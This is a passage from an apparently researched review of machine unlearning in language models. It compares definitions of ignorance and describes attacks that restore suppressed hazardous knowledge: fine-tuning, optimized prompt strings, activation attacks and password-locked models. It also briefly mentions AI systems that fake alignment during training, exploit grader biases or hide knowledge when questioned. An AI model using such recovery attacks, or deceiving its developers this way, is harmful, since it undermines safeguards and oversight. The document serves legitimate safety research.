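- Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from further training and has nothing to do with the deleted example.

The other two, which are errors of approximation, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

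Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a good answer to a different question. They approximate the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/N) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the finished weights, D penalises changed predictions on the training data, and λ sets the penalty for moving the weights. For the usual training objective of a language model, D is a KL divergence. The result is a network that fits z less well but otherwise stays as it was. Bae and colleagues call the change in the weights the *proximal Bregman response*.

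They argue that this is often what people want to know, such as when searching for mislabelled examples. But it is a poor substitute for the retraining standard, because a person who wants a record deleted is asking about a network that never trained on it, and the penalty D ties the new network to predictions that the record may have shaped.

Later research has largely accepted the change of question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) defines influence in language models through the proximal Bregman response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on the influence of groups of examples, uses that response instead of retraining as its standard of accuracy. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original influence functions as performing poorly in practice. Some recent methods try to estimate the effect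 of actual retraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk mention MAGIC (2025) among the attribution methods that people can apply to large models without retraining them.

Attribution can also make unlearning faster. *When unlearning is free* (2025) estimates which examples in a forget set had little influence and leaves them out of unlearning. This cut the running time of the competition's three best methods by up to half, with little loss of performance. However, it could wrongly leave out duplicates, because each one has almost no influence on its own.

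### Two runs with the same seed

Golatkar and colleagues' *local forgetting bound* replaces thousands of runs with pairs. Runs with different seeds differ even on identical data, but if the seeds are the same, any difference must come from the data. For a seed s, Golatkar and colleagues prove that

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | R) ) ≤ E_s[ KL( P(S(w) | D, s) ‖ P(S₀(w) | R, s) ) ].

The left side is the divergence between the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights across all seeds. The right side is the average of the divergences computed separately for each seed. The inequality holds because mixing the outcomes of many seeds can lower the divergence below this average but cannot raise it above.

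As with Harutyunyan and colleagues' measure of what one example contributes, a fixed seed makes the divergence infinite unless the developer adds random noise to the weights. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the right side becomes

½ E_s[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ],

where h(w) are the unlearned weights before the noise, and w′ are the weights from retraining with the same seed.

Suppose a network has two weights, and that for every seed the unlearned values differ from the retrained ones by 0.1 and 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is

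½ × (0.1² + 0.2²) / 0.1² = 2.5 nats,

or about 3.6 bits. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.) A bound of this size rules out very little. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, and an observer could learn almost nothing about the forgotten data.

Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the network less accurate. When Golatkar and colleagues removed the 100 face images, their two methods raised the error on new images to about 14%, compared with 10% after retraining, and still left the bound at roughly 3,000 nats. When they removed a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the bound was around 400,000 nats.

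The bound is so large partly because it adds up the differences in all the weights. If every weight differs by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, each adds 0.005 nats. The total is 50,000 nats for a network with 10 million weights and 40 million nats for a model with 8 billion. The inequality still holds for a large model, but the noise needed for a useful guarantee would probably ruin the model.

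The bound still requires retraining, since w′ comes from a full training run without the forget set. It also depends on training being stable, so that a small change in the data leads to a small change in the weights. Golatkar and colleagues encouraged this by starting from networks that had already trained on similar images. They note that small disturbances early in training can lead to a very different final network. If that happens when a language model trains from scratch, w and w′ may end up far apart even with the same seed, which would make the bound very large no matter how little the model learned from the deleted pages.

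## Testing one model by trying to recover the facts

Most of the estimates so far need extra networks trained on different data. A developer who has only one unlearned model can attack it instead. If the attack makes the model output a fact that the attacker did not supply and could not have guessed, the weights must have contained it.

The obvious attack is to train the model on the forget set again and see how quickly it improves. But a model that has truly lost a fact will also learn it when someone teaches it. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test of their zero-information condition in which the attacker never trains on the facts that count:

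1. The developer collects facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another.
2. The developer unlearns all of them.
3. The attacker receives a random part of the facts, T, and fine-tunes the unlearned model on it.
4. The attacker asks the model about the remaining facts, V.

A method that only suppresses facts will probably suppress them all in much the same way, so training on T should also restore V. If the method has removed the facts, nothing in T can restore V.

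### The results of 2024

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Three of their four datasets contained facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Many WMDP questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. The fourth dataset contained the invented birthdays. Each time, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157, with four options per question. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so that an unlearning method could not pass by suppressing only one format.

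They tested three unlearning methods. *Gradient difference* fine-tunes the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. *RMU* pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it reads text from the forget set. The third was Random Incorrect Answer. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%, and then calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T).

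The recovery rate for facts from the original training was above 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough that the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, training on T still restored most of the dates.

For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer fell below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had taught the model the birthdays only superficially, which made them easier to remove. If so, the dataset whose facts are most certain to be independent is also the least like the knowledge developers want to delete.

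The birthday result was also sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the facts after all three methods. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, and the attack then failed to recover most of the birthdays after two of the methods.

### What a ratio of 35% means

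A recovery rate of 35% may mean that none of the knowledge survived, rather than a third of it. If the original model scores 98% on questions with four options, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 26%.

Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model they had never taught the birthdays. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, a little above chance, perhaps because the attack tries six learning rates and six lengths of training and reports the best result. If the original model scored 90%, an accuracy of 31.2% would be a recovery rate of 35%. The two methods that had recovery rates below 35% may therefore have left nothing that this attack could recover.

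A better ratio subtracts what a never-taught model achieves:

(unlearned − never taught) / (original − never taught).

Suppose the three accuracies after training on T are 34%, 31.2% and 98%. The simple ratio is 35%, and the corrected one is 4%.

The same correction lowers the high figures, though by less. If an original model scores 60% and an unlearned one 53%, the simple ratio is 88%. Subtracting 25 percentage points from each score first gives 80%, so most of the knowledge still came back. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that never learned about the twentieth century, so one has to assume a baseline for those facts rather than measure it.

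### How many bits a score implies

Fano's inequality turns accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For k equally likely answers and an error rate e,

I ≥ log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If an attacker gets 70% of four-option questions right, then e is 0.3, and the weights hold at least 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits per question.

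| Accuracy on four options | Minimum information per question |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 31.2% | 0.01 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 70% | 0.64 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 98% | 1.83 bits |

As with the eraser that writes a random wrong year, an attacker who is always wrong still rules out one option.

The inequality applies to one question across many possible worlds, but the attacker has many questions in one world. This makes little difference for the birthdays because a random number generator drew each year separately. Accuracy over many questions therefore estimates accuracy over many draws, and the bits for separate questions add up. An accuracy of 70% on 157 birthdays would imply about 100 bits in total. Historical dates did not come from a random number generator, so applying the inequality to them requires imagining a random draw.

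Sampling error can also affect the result. Deeb and Roger estimate theirs at up to 5.5 percentage points for two runs of 157 questions each, so a measured accuracy of 70% could be a true accuracy of 64.5%, which implies only 0.5 bits.

The attacker has T as well as the weights, so strictly these bits measure what the weights reveal about V to someone who already knows T. An eraser could in principle encrypt the answers in V, using the answers in T as a one-time pad. The weights alone would then contain no information about V, but the attack might still succeed. An ordinary unlearning method is unlikely to do this by accident.

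### Whether the attack teaches the answers

The argument fails if training on T helps a model that never knew V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that this can happen. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had never encountered these authors. Its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly. Since the authors are unconnected to one another, the model must have picked up cues in the questions, perhaps that the right options were longer than the wrong ones.

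Cues of this kind could have raised some of the 2024 scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of the recovery. A question with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 has few such cues. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, which could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, raised accuracy to 62.4%.

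Prompts can carry information too. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions, and with it the model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 questions correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that this many right answers amount to about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the string could hold the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions but was also guided by the original model's internal activity, so any other answers in the string would have had to come from that model.

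To test whether a prompt can transfer knowledge in this way, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test itself and used it to find a string. Adding that string to the prompt raised an ordinary copy's test score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers, or it may have made the model better at using information it already contained.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests how the facts in V could return even if training on T does not teach them. A model can learn a fact in one form of request and fail to produce it in another. A little training on the second form then improves its answers about facts it has never seen in that form. In Deeb and Roger's attack, training on T may likewise teach the model how to answer multiple-choice questions about things it had stopped discussing.

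The form of the training text seems to matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models recovered more after training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones than on sentences about the same topic. Feng and colleagues found that recovery needed fewer examples when the examples used the same format as the unlearning. An attacker who picks the wrong format may therefore recover little and wrongly conclude that the facts are gone.

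### When nothing comes back

An attacker's low accuracy sets no upper limit on the information in the weights. Fano's inequality converts any attacker's accuracy into a minimum, but only the best possible attacker's accuracy would also give a maximum. If that accuracy were 70%, the weights could hold at most 1.4 bits per question. They would reach that maximum if they settled 40% of the questions completely and narrowed the rest to two equally likely options. When an ordinary attacker scores 25%, the weights may still hold all 2 bits in a form that the attack does not extract.

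Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that would defeat their test. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, while making the model keep others. The first half still contained every birthday, and the second half had to learn whose birthdays not to give. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

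They also attacked a model that Rosati and colleagues had protected against fine-tuning. The attack succeeded, but only after a wider search for a good learning rate and training length. They expect the attack to fail against a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not help recover the others.

A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a worse case, in which a developer might train a model to recall dangerous facts only when the prompt contains a password, so that nobody could extract them without it, even with a copy of the weights. The test would not recover the facts, although the model still contained them. The commenter considered it hopeless to protect facts this strongly against fine-tuning by an attacker with full access, and thought the test was usable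 for that reason.

*Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes a much simpler example from memory research, an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard. After they had forgotten some, practising part of the keyboard also brought back positions they had not practised. Simple neural networks show the same effect. Each association is spread over all the weights, so relearning some associations pushes the weights back towards their earlier values.

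Whether this test works depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that, in linear networks, relearning some associations improves the others if random noise caused the forgetting, but makes them worse if the weights decayed towards zero. Suppose such a network has learned unrelated random answers, zero on average, to two inputs of length 1 whose dot product is 0.6. Relearning the first answer reduces the average squared error on the second by 36% if noise caused the forgetting, but increases it by 36% if every weight shrank by half. The shrunken weights still contain both answers in full, since doubling the weights recovers them.

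Fine-tuning can also destroy facts that it does not cover. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined a language model's knowledge of the code numbers for biological terms. During fine-tuning, the model lost 24 of the 43 codes it had known, and was far more likely to lose codes missing from the fine-tuning data. Training on T could damage V in the same way and make a model appear to know less than it did. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate partly accounts for this, because they trained the original model in the same way.

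### How fast a model relearns

Many researchers measure how quickly a model relearns the forgotten material itself. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline. If a model needs 50 training steps to regain a fact, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model that never learned the fact would need.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, supplied the baseline by using models small enough to retrain. They trained one model, with 100 million weights, on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and its retrained counterpart on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the retrained model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. They also trained a network with random starting weights on the retrained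 model's predictions.

All three networks now behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean by any test of its outputs. Lee and colleagues then trained each network on Korean for up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the retrained and fresh networks, which took about as long as each other. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where a model with 300 million weights had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

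Relearning time, one of Golatkar and colleagues' readouts, differed even though the networks' predictions agreed. This is strong evidence that matching outputs does not remove the information in the weights.

A retrained model is an even more important baseline when facts imply one another. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to score possible facts. These systems keep training as new facts arrive. A retrained system can then infer some of the deleted facts from the others, so Fazel and colleagues subtract its improvement:

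leakage = (unlearned system's gain on the forgotten facts) − (retrained system's gain).

If the first gains 20 points and the second 10, the leakage is 10 points. In one test, a system treated with an unlearning method called GraphDPO at first ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as the retrained system did. Even after this subtraction, further training on other true facts, with no attacker involved, undid about as much forgetting as the method had achieved.

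### The Harry Potter-shaped hole

A model may relearn facts quickly even if they had been fully removed. In a comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a reader imagined a magic scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a "Harry Potter-shaped hole", so that the model could relearn everything after a little fine-tuning. Someone using the test would then wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been hidden in the model all along.

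Roger replied that such a hole might not protect anyone. If fine-tuning can easily recover the facts from it, a malicious user might do the same, or a model working against its developers might notice the hole and use it to answer. He added that much depends on the technique used to make the hole, and that he had no good idea what a suitable one would look like.

Roger's side of the argument is stronger for independent facts. If removing 1948 leaves a different gap than removing 1949 would have, the weights still hold information about the year, even if nobody would describe it as a stored fact. If the gaps are the same, training on unrelated facts cannot favour 1948 over 1949. So when a model recovers random birthdays without being shown them again, an easily filled gap is not an alternative explanation.

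The objection is stronger for Harry Potter, because a model that relearns some of those facts can infer others without having stored them. It is also stronger against tests of how fast a model learns. A model may learn new facts about wizards quickly because it has kept a general understanding of boarding schools and magic.

An experiment with speech supports this. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another, as happens to a child adopted abroad. Models that started with German later relearned it faster than models that started with English or were never exposed to German. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between models. The advantage shrank most when they replaced the earliest layers, which process sound before the network identifies individual speech sounds. The models had apparently kept a way of processing the sounds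 of German, which is possible without retaining any German words.

Lee and colleagues' bilingual model may have kept something similar. Its quick relearning shows that its weights still contained information from the Korean text, but not whether they contained any particular fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* offers some support for using relearning speed as evidence about single facts. The best predictor of which codes a model acquired during fine-tuning was whether it already had latent knowledge of them. But a developer who wants to know whether a model still holds a particular date learns more from Deeb and Roger's test than from measuring how quickly the model relearns it.

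### Reading the network's activity

An auditor can also leave the weights unchanged and train a probe, a small program that reads answers from the network's internal activity. That activity depends only on the weights and the prompt, so if the prompt reveals nothing about the answer, a successful probe shows that the weights contain information about it.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, showed that tests of outputs can miss a great deal. They retrained only the last layer of an image classifier to avoid one class of pictures. The retraining took 6.2 seconds, and the classifier did very well on the usual tests, although the rest of the network was unchanged. They then gave networks from several published unlearning methods a new last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the original data. Some of these networks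 recognised more than 82% of pictures from the forgotten class.

A network retrained without the class reached up to 41% in the same test, well above the 10% that guessing would give. It had never trained on those pictures, but the shapes and textures it had learned from other classes were enough for a new last layer to use. Jeon and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's result. For each layer, they estimate the mutual information between the activity and a label that records whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class. After adding up the layers, they calculate

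(unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

If the totals are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 bits, the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the unlearned network matches the retrained one, and 1 means it has kept everything. SALUN, a published method that looked successful when judged by its outputs, scored 0.94. Another method scored −0.35, so its network's activity revealed less about the class than a retrained network's would.

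Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models and TOFU's invented authors. They split the information about whether a text was in the forget set into a part found only in the original model's activity and a part also found in the unlearned model's activity. To estimate the shared part, they trained one simple classifier on each model and required the two classifiers to make the same predictions. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the shared part was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 bits after RMU, compared with 0.002 bits for a retrained model.

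RMU did best in Goel and colleagues' audit, but Deeb and Roger's attack reversed its unlearning on every dataset. The two tests used different facts, and the audit measured whether the model treats a text as familiar rather than whether it knows an answer. The audit's classifiers may also have been too simple to decode the activity that RMU scrambles.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained stronger probes, one at each layer, to write out full answers. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%. The probes recovered a lot of hazardous biology from a model that had undergone RMU, where simple classifiers had found little. This design resembles Deeb and Roger's, except that the training changes only the probe. In both designs, training may pick up cues from the questions, so a high score should be compared with the score of a model that never knew the facts.

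A failed probe, however strong, is weak evidence that the model lacks the facts, because it covers only the activity that the auditor's prompts produce. The password-protected model would have the facts in its weights, but they might never appear in its activity unless the prompt contained the password.

### What later methods achieve

The 2024 results cover the methods available at the time. Later methods are harder to reverse, though most of the evidence for this comes from relearning tests rather than tests on independent facts.

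Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains a model against probes designed to recover the forgotten material from its activity. They tested it on news articles, scoring how much of the original wording a model could reproduce. The original model scored 56.3, and both PARS and SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, reduced the score to nearly zero. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, the score rose to 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM. The PARS score is about 35% lower than the SAM score, although the paper's text gives 61%. On the invented authors, PARS did no better after relearning than an older method.

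Fazel and colleagues' method predicts how later training will change the numbers that forgotten and new facts share, and makes edits that this training is unlikely to reverse. It leaked 46–82% less than the best earlier method, depending on the dataset and the type of embedding. The prediction relies on each fact involving only three short lists of numbers, so it does not carry over directly to language models.

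Lee and colleagues built on their finding that a fresh network trained to copy another does not inherit its hidden abilities. This kind of training, called *distillation*, is already commonly used to copy larger or older networks. They first suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into a fresh network. The student reads the original text but learns only from the teacher's predictions, so an ability the teacher never expresses is hard to pass on. The student can still learn abilities that the teacher continues to show. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

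Distilling into a completely fresh network costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The damaged copy then learns from the suppressed model until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

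Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the repair then took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining would take, and only 0.01% of the training data had to be labeled as wanted or unwanted. Needing fewer labels may matter more than needing less computation, because perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

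Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. Shrinking alone deletes nothing, as the example of the halved weights shows, so any information that was lost must have been lost during the repair. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many bits remained, and their evidence is that the model relearned slowly.

UNDO was less impressive on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used it to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model became harder to retrain under all seven attacks they tried, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data.

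## Whether these definitions match what safety requires

A developer who removes knowledge for safety reasons may be worried about a user seeking hazardous help, someone with the weights who wants to restore the knowledge, or the system itself. Each worry requires a different degree of ignorance in the model.

If a model contains a method for making a virus spread more easily but runs only on the developer's servers, users can reach the model only through prompts. The developer can train it to refuse and filter prompts and answers, so the method could stay in the weights as long as no prompt brings it out. That condition is still demanding. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning.

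Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. Safety then depends on how much an attacker must spend to restore the method, and how much of that expense the weights save.

A system that works against its developers might use the method without a user asking it to, or take advantage of what it knows about its own situation. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mentions systems that exploit the known biases of human graders, or that pretend to agree during training so that developers won't change the systems' goals. Such a system might also hide what it knows when questioned. Roger expects fine-tuning tests like his and Deeb's to work better in this case, because the training pushes the model to try to answer.

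### How each definition fares

| Definition of ignorance | A user asks for help | Someone with the weights restores the knowledge | The system uses the knowledge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero information (wide reading) | Stricter than necessary | Nothing to restore, but the attacker can teach it afresh | Cannot recall or deduce it, but can look it up |
| No usable information | Enough if V covers every prompt | Enough if V covers every affordable attack | Enough if V covers all the system's own reasoning |
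| No memorization beyond a reference model | Allows whatever the reference model can work out | Usual estimate misses suppressed facts | Allows deduction, and the estimate misses suppressed facts |
| Match with a retrained model | Allows whatever the retained data teach | No advantage over a model trained without the data | Allows deduction from the retained data |

Deeb and Roger concede that zero information is more than safety strictly requires. They prefer this standard anyway because nobody can try every malicious prompt, and researchers have often overestimated how well models resist such prompts.

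Meeting the stricter condition can require removing useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum. On the wide reading, a model with zero information about those formulas would have to lose much of the chemistry too. They think removal is more feasible for a few items that are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus.

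Usable information looks like the best fit because the developer can choose the family V to match the threat, but the difficulty then lies in choosing V. For published weights, the developer must anticipate every attack that someone has the resources to carry out, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The retraining standard promises less, but researchers can find out what it achieves by training a model without the data and attacking it.

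### A model trained without the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and others on the same amount of text after removing documents about dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. They built two filters from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. The strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that contained more science. In tests, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The weak filter added a trained classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged,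 and removed only 5% of the documents there.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, which cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. In one format, the model chose among four options. In the other, it never saw the options together, and the researchers checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% in both formats and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

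| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the simple correction for guessing, the first column implies that the unfiltered model knew 24% of the answers and the strongly filtered model knew 14%. In the second column, the strongly filtered model does no better than chance. Part of the difference may come from cues in the wording, and part from knowledge of general biology, which can help a model rule out an option without supplying the answer.

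O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions with the most obvious cues. In the original test, someone who always picked the longest option would get 46% right. They showed three other language models the options without the questions, and each scored between 50% and 55%. They then dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868 for the multiple-choice test.

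However, the dropped questions also tested knowledge, not just the use of shortcuts. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right and the strongly filtered model 49%, a larger gap than on the remaining questions. If cues in the wording had been enough, filtering out biology should have made little difference. Even without seeing the question, the three models may sometimes have recognised a true statement among false ones, which takes knowledge.

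The filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions that contained none of the blocked terms. Both gained about two percentage points on the biology test, so the gap between them remained.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

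The most important attack on published weights is further training on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics, or 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack throughout, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

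They compared filtering with one of the best of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes unwanted topics. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. We would expect this if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering keeps it out.

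Circuit breaking protected better than filtering when the attacker put 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt. Attacks that directly altered the model's internal activity were surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall.

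These are weak models by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the original biology test, and a more capable model might work out more from the same filtered text. Roger warns that experiments on small models can't fully predict how well a filter will work on a large one, so a developer may have to get the filter right the first time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies the amount of computation required as the main limitation of such methods. This is a serious obstacle for a developer who would have to retrain an existing model, but a minor one for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, because running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

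### When someone supplies the facts

A model that has never been trained on a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstracts.

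*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had argued that this was unavoidable. In its example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what a cat is and still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about tigers as before. Unlearning can at best leave a model as if it had never trained on a concept, and such a model can still learn the definition from a prompt.

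Zero information between the weights and a fact is compatible with all this, because the missing information arrives with the prompt. The definition is correct about the weights, but the user is dealing with the weights, the prompt and perhaps a search engine together. If P stands for everything the system can read while it works, the relevant quantity is closer to

I(U, P; Y),

where U is the unlearned weights and Y the answer. No change to the weights can bring this to zero if P contains the answer.

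O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a dangerous passage with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little and its ability to use the passage may not matter much. This reply works when the passage is the hard thing to get. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe but cannot follow it and needs the model to explain the difficult steps. In another of their cases, the user lacks a single detail, harmless on its own, about a chemical reaction. The danger in these cases comes from the model's general competence and the user's own knowledge, which remain even if the recipe is left out of the training data.

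Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. Filtering can help when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

Dependence on the prompt can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use biology and connect it to a biology database only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would then have access to the database, while an anonymous user would get the same model weights without it.

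### Why a skill has no forget set

The definitions fit facts much better than skills. The zero-information definition requires Y to be an answer that could have been different. The WHO could have been founded in 1949, but it isn't clear what should vary when the question is whether a model can program. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* partly solves this by treating a skill as depending on pieces of information. To write Python, a model must know Python's syntax, and to write a function that calls itself, it must know that pattern or be able to reinvent it. Roger thought the models of the time could not reinvent it.

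The definition handles syntax well, because Python's designers could have chosen a different keyword for defining a function. It doesn't handle recursion as well, because a function that calls itself would work in any alternative world, even if the corpus contained no examples of one.

The retraining standard avoids this problem because it varies the data while holding the truth fixed. But the developer must say which data teach the skill. Every program in the corpus teaches some programming, and so do textbooks, bug reports and arguments on forums. Mathematics and plain instructions in English probably help as well. Leaving out everything that contributes would ruin the model for other purposes. If the developer leaves out only some of it, the definition of the skill doesn't determine which data to exclude. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such general abilities from their definition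 of unlearning for this reason.

Training a model on some facts and then testing it on others also doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger's test requires two sets of questions where learning to answer one set doesn't help with the other, and nobody can divide programming that way. A model that practises on one set of problems gets better at the other even if it had lost the skill completely.

Barez and colleagues say that removing the effect of particular training examples is comparatively easy, and that removing knowledge spread over many examples is harder. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still, and the hardest to remove are abilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills. For example, a model that has lost all descriptions of software attacks might still work out an attack from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues argue from examples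 like this and do not measure how often it happens.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but tried to keep the model's general programming ability. The filtered model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Removing much more of the hacking skill might have required removing some of the programming skill Moonshot wanted to sell.

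Tendencies are a third case, besides facts and skills. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as a laboratory technique, but not for rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, based on a few sets of models.

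### Keeping facts from the system itself

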